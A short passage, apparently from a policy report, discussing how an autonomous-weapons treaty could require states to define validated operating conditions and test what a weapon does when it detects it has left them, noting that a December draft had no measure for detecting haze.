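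The two approaches could be combined. A treaty could require each state to define a weapon's validated conditions, give the weapon a way to detect when it has left them, and test what it does next, while leaving the figures to national policy. The mines protocol did set figures, though a self-destruct timer is much easier to specify than a recognizer. The December draft included measures for testing and deactivating the weapon, but none for detecting haze. A munition could therefore meet all of the draft's design measures and still attack in conditions where nobody had tested it, without warning anyone.
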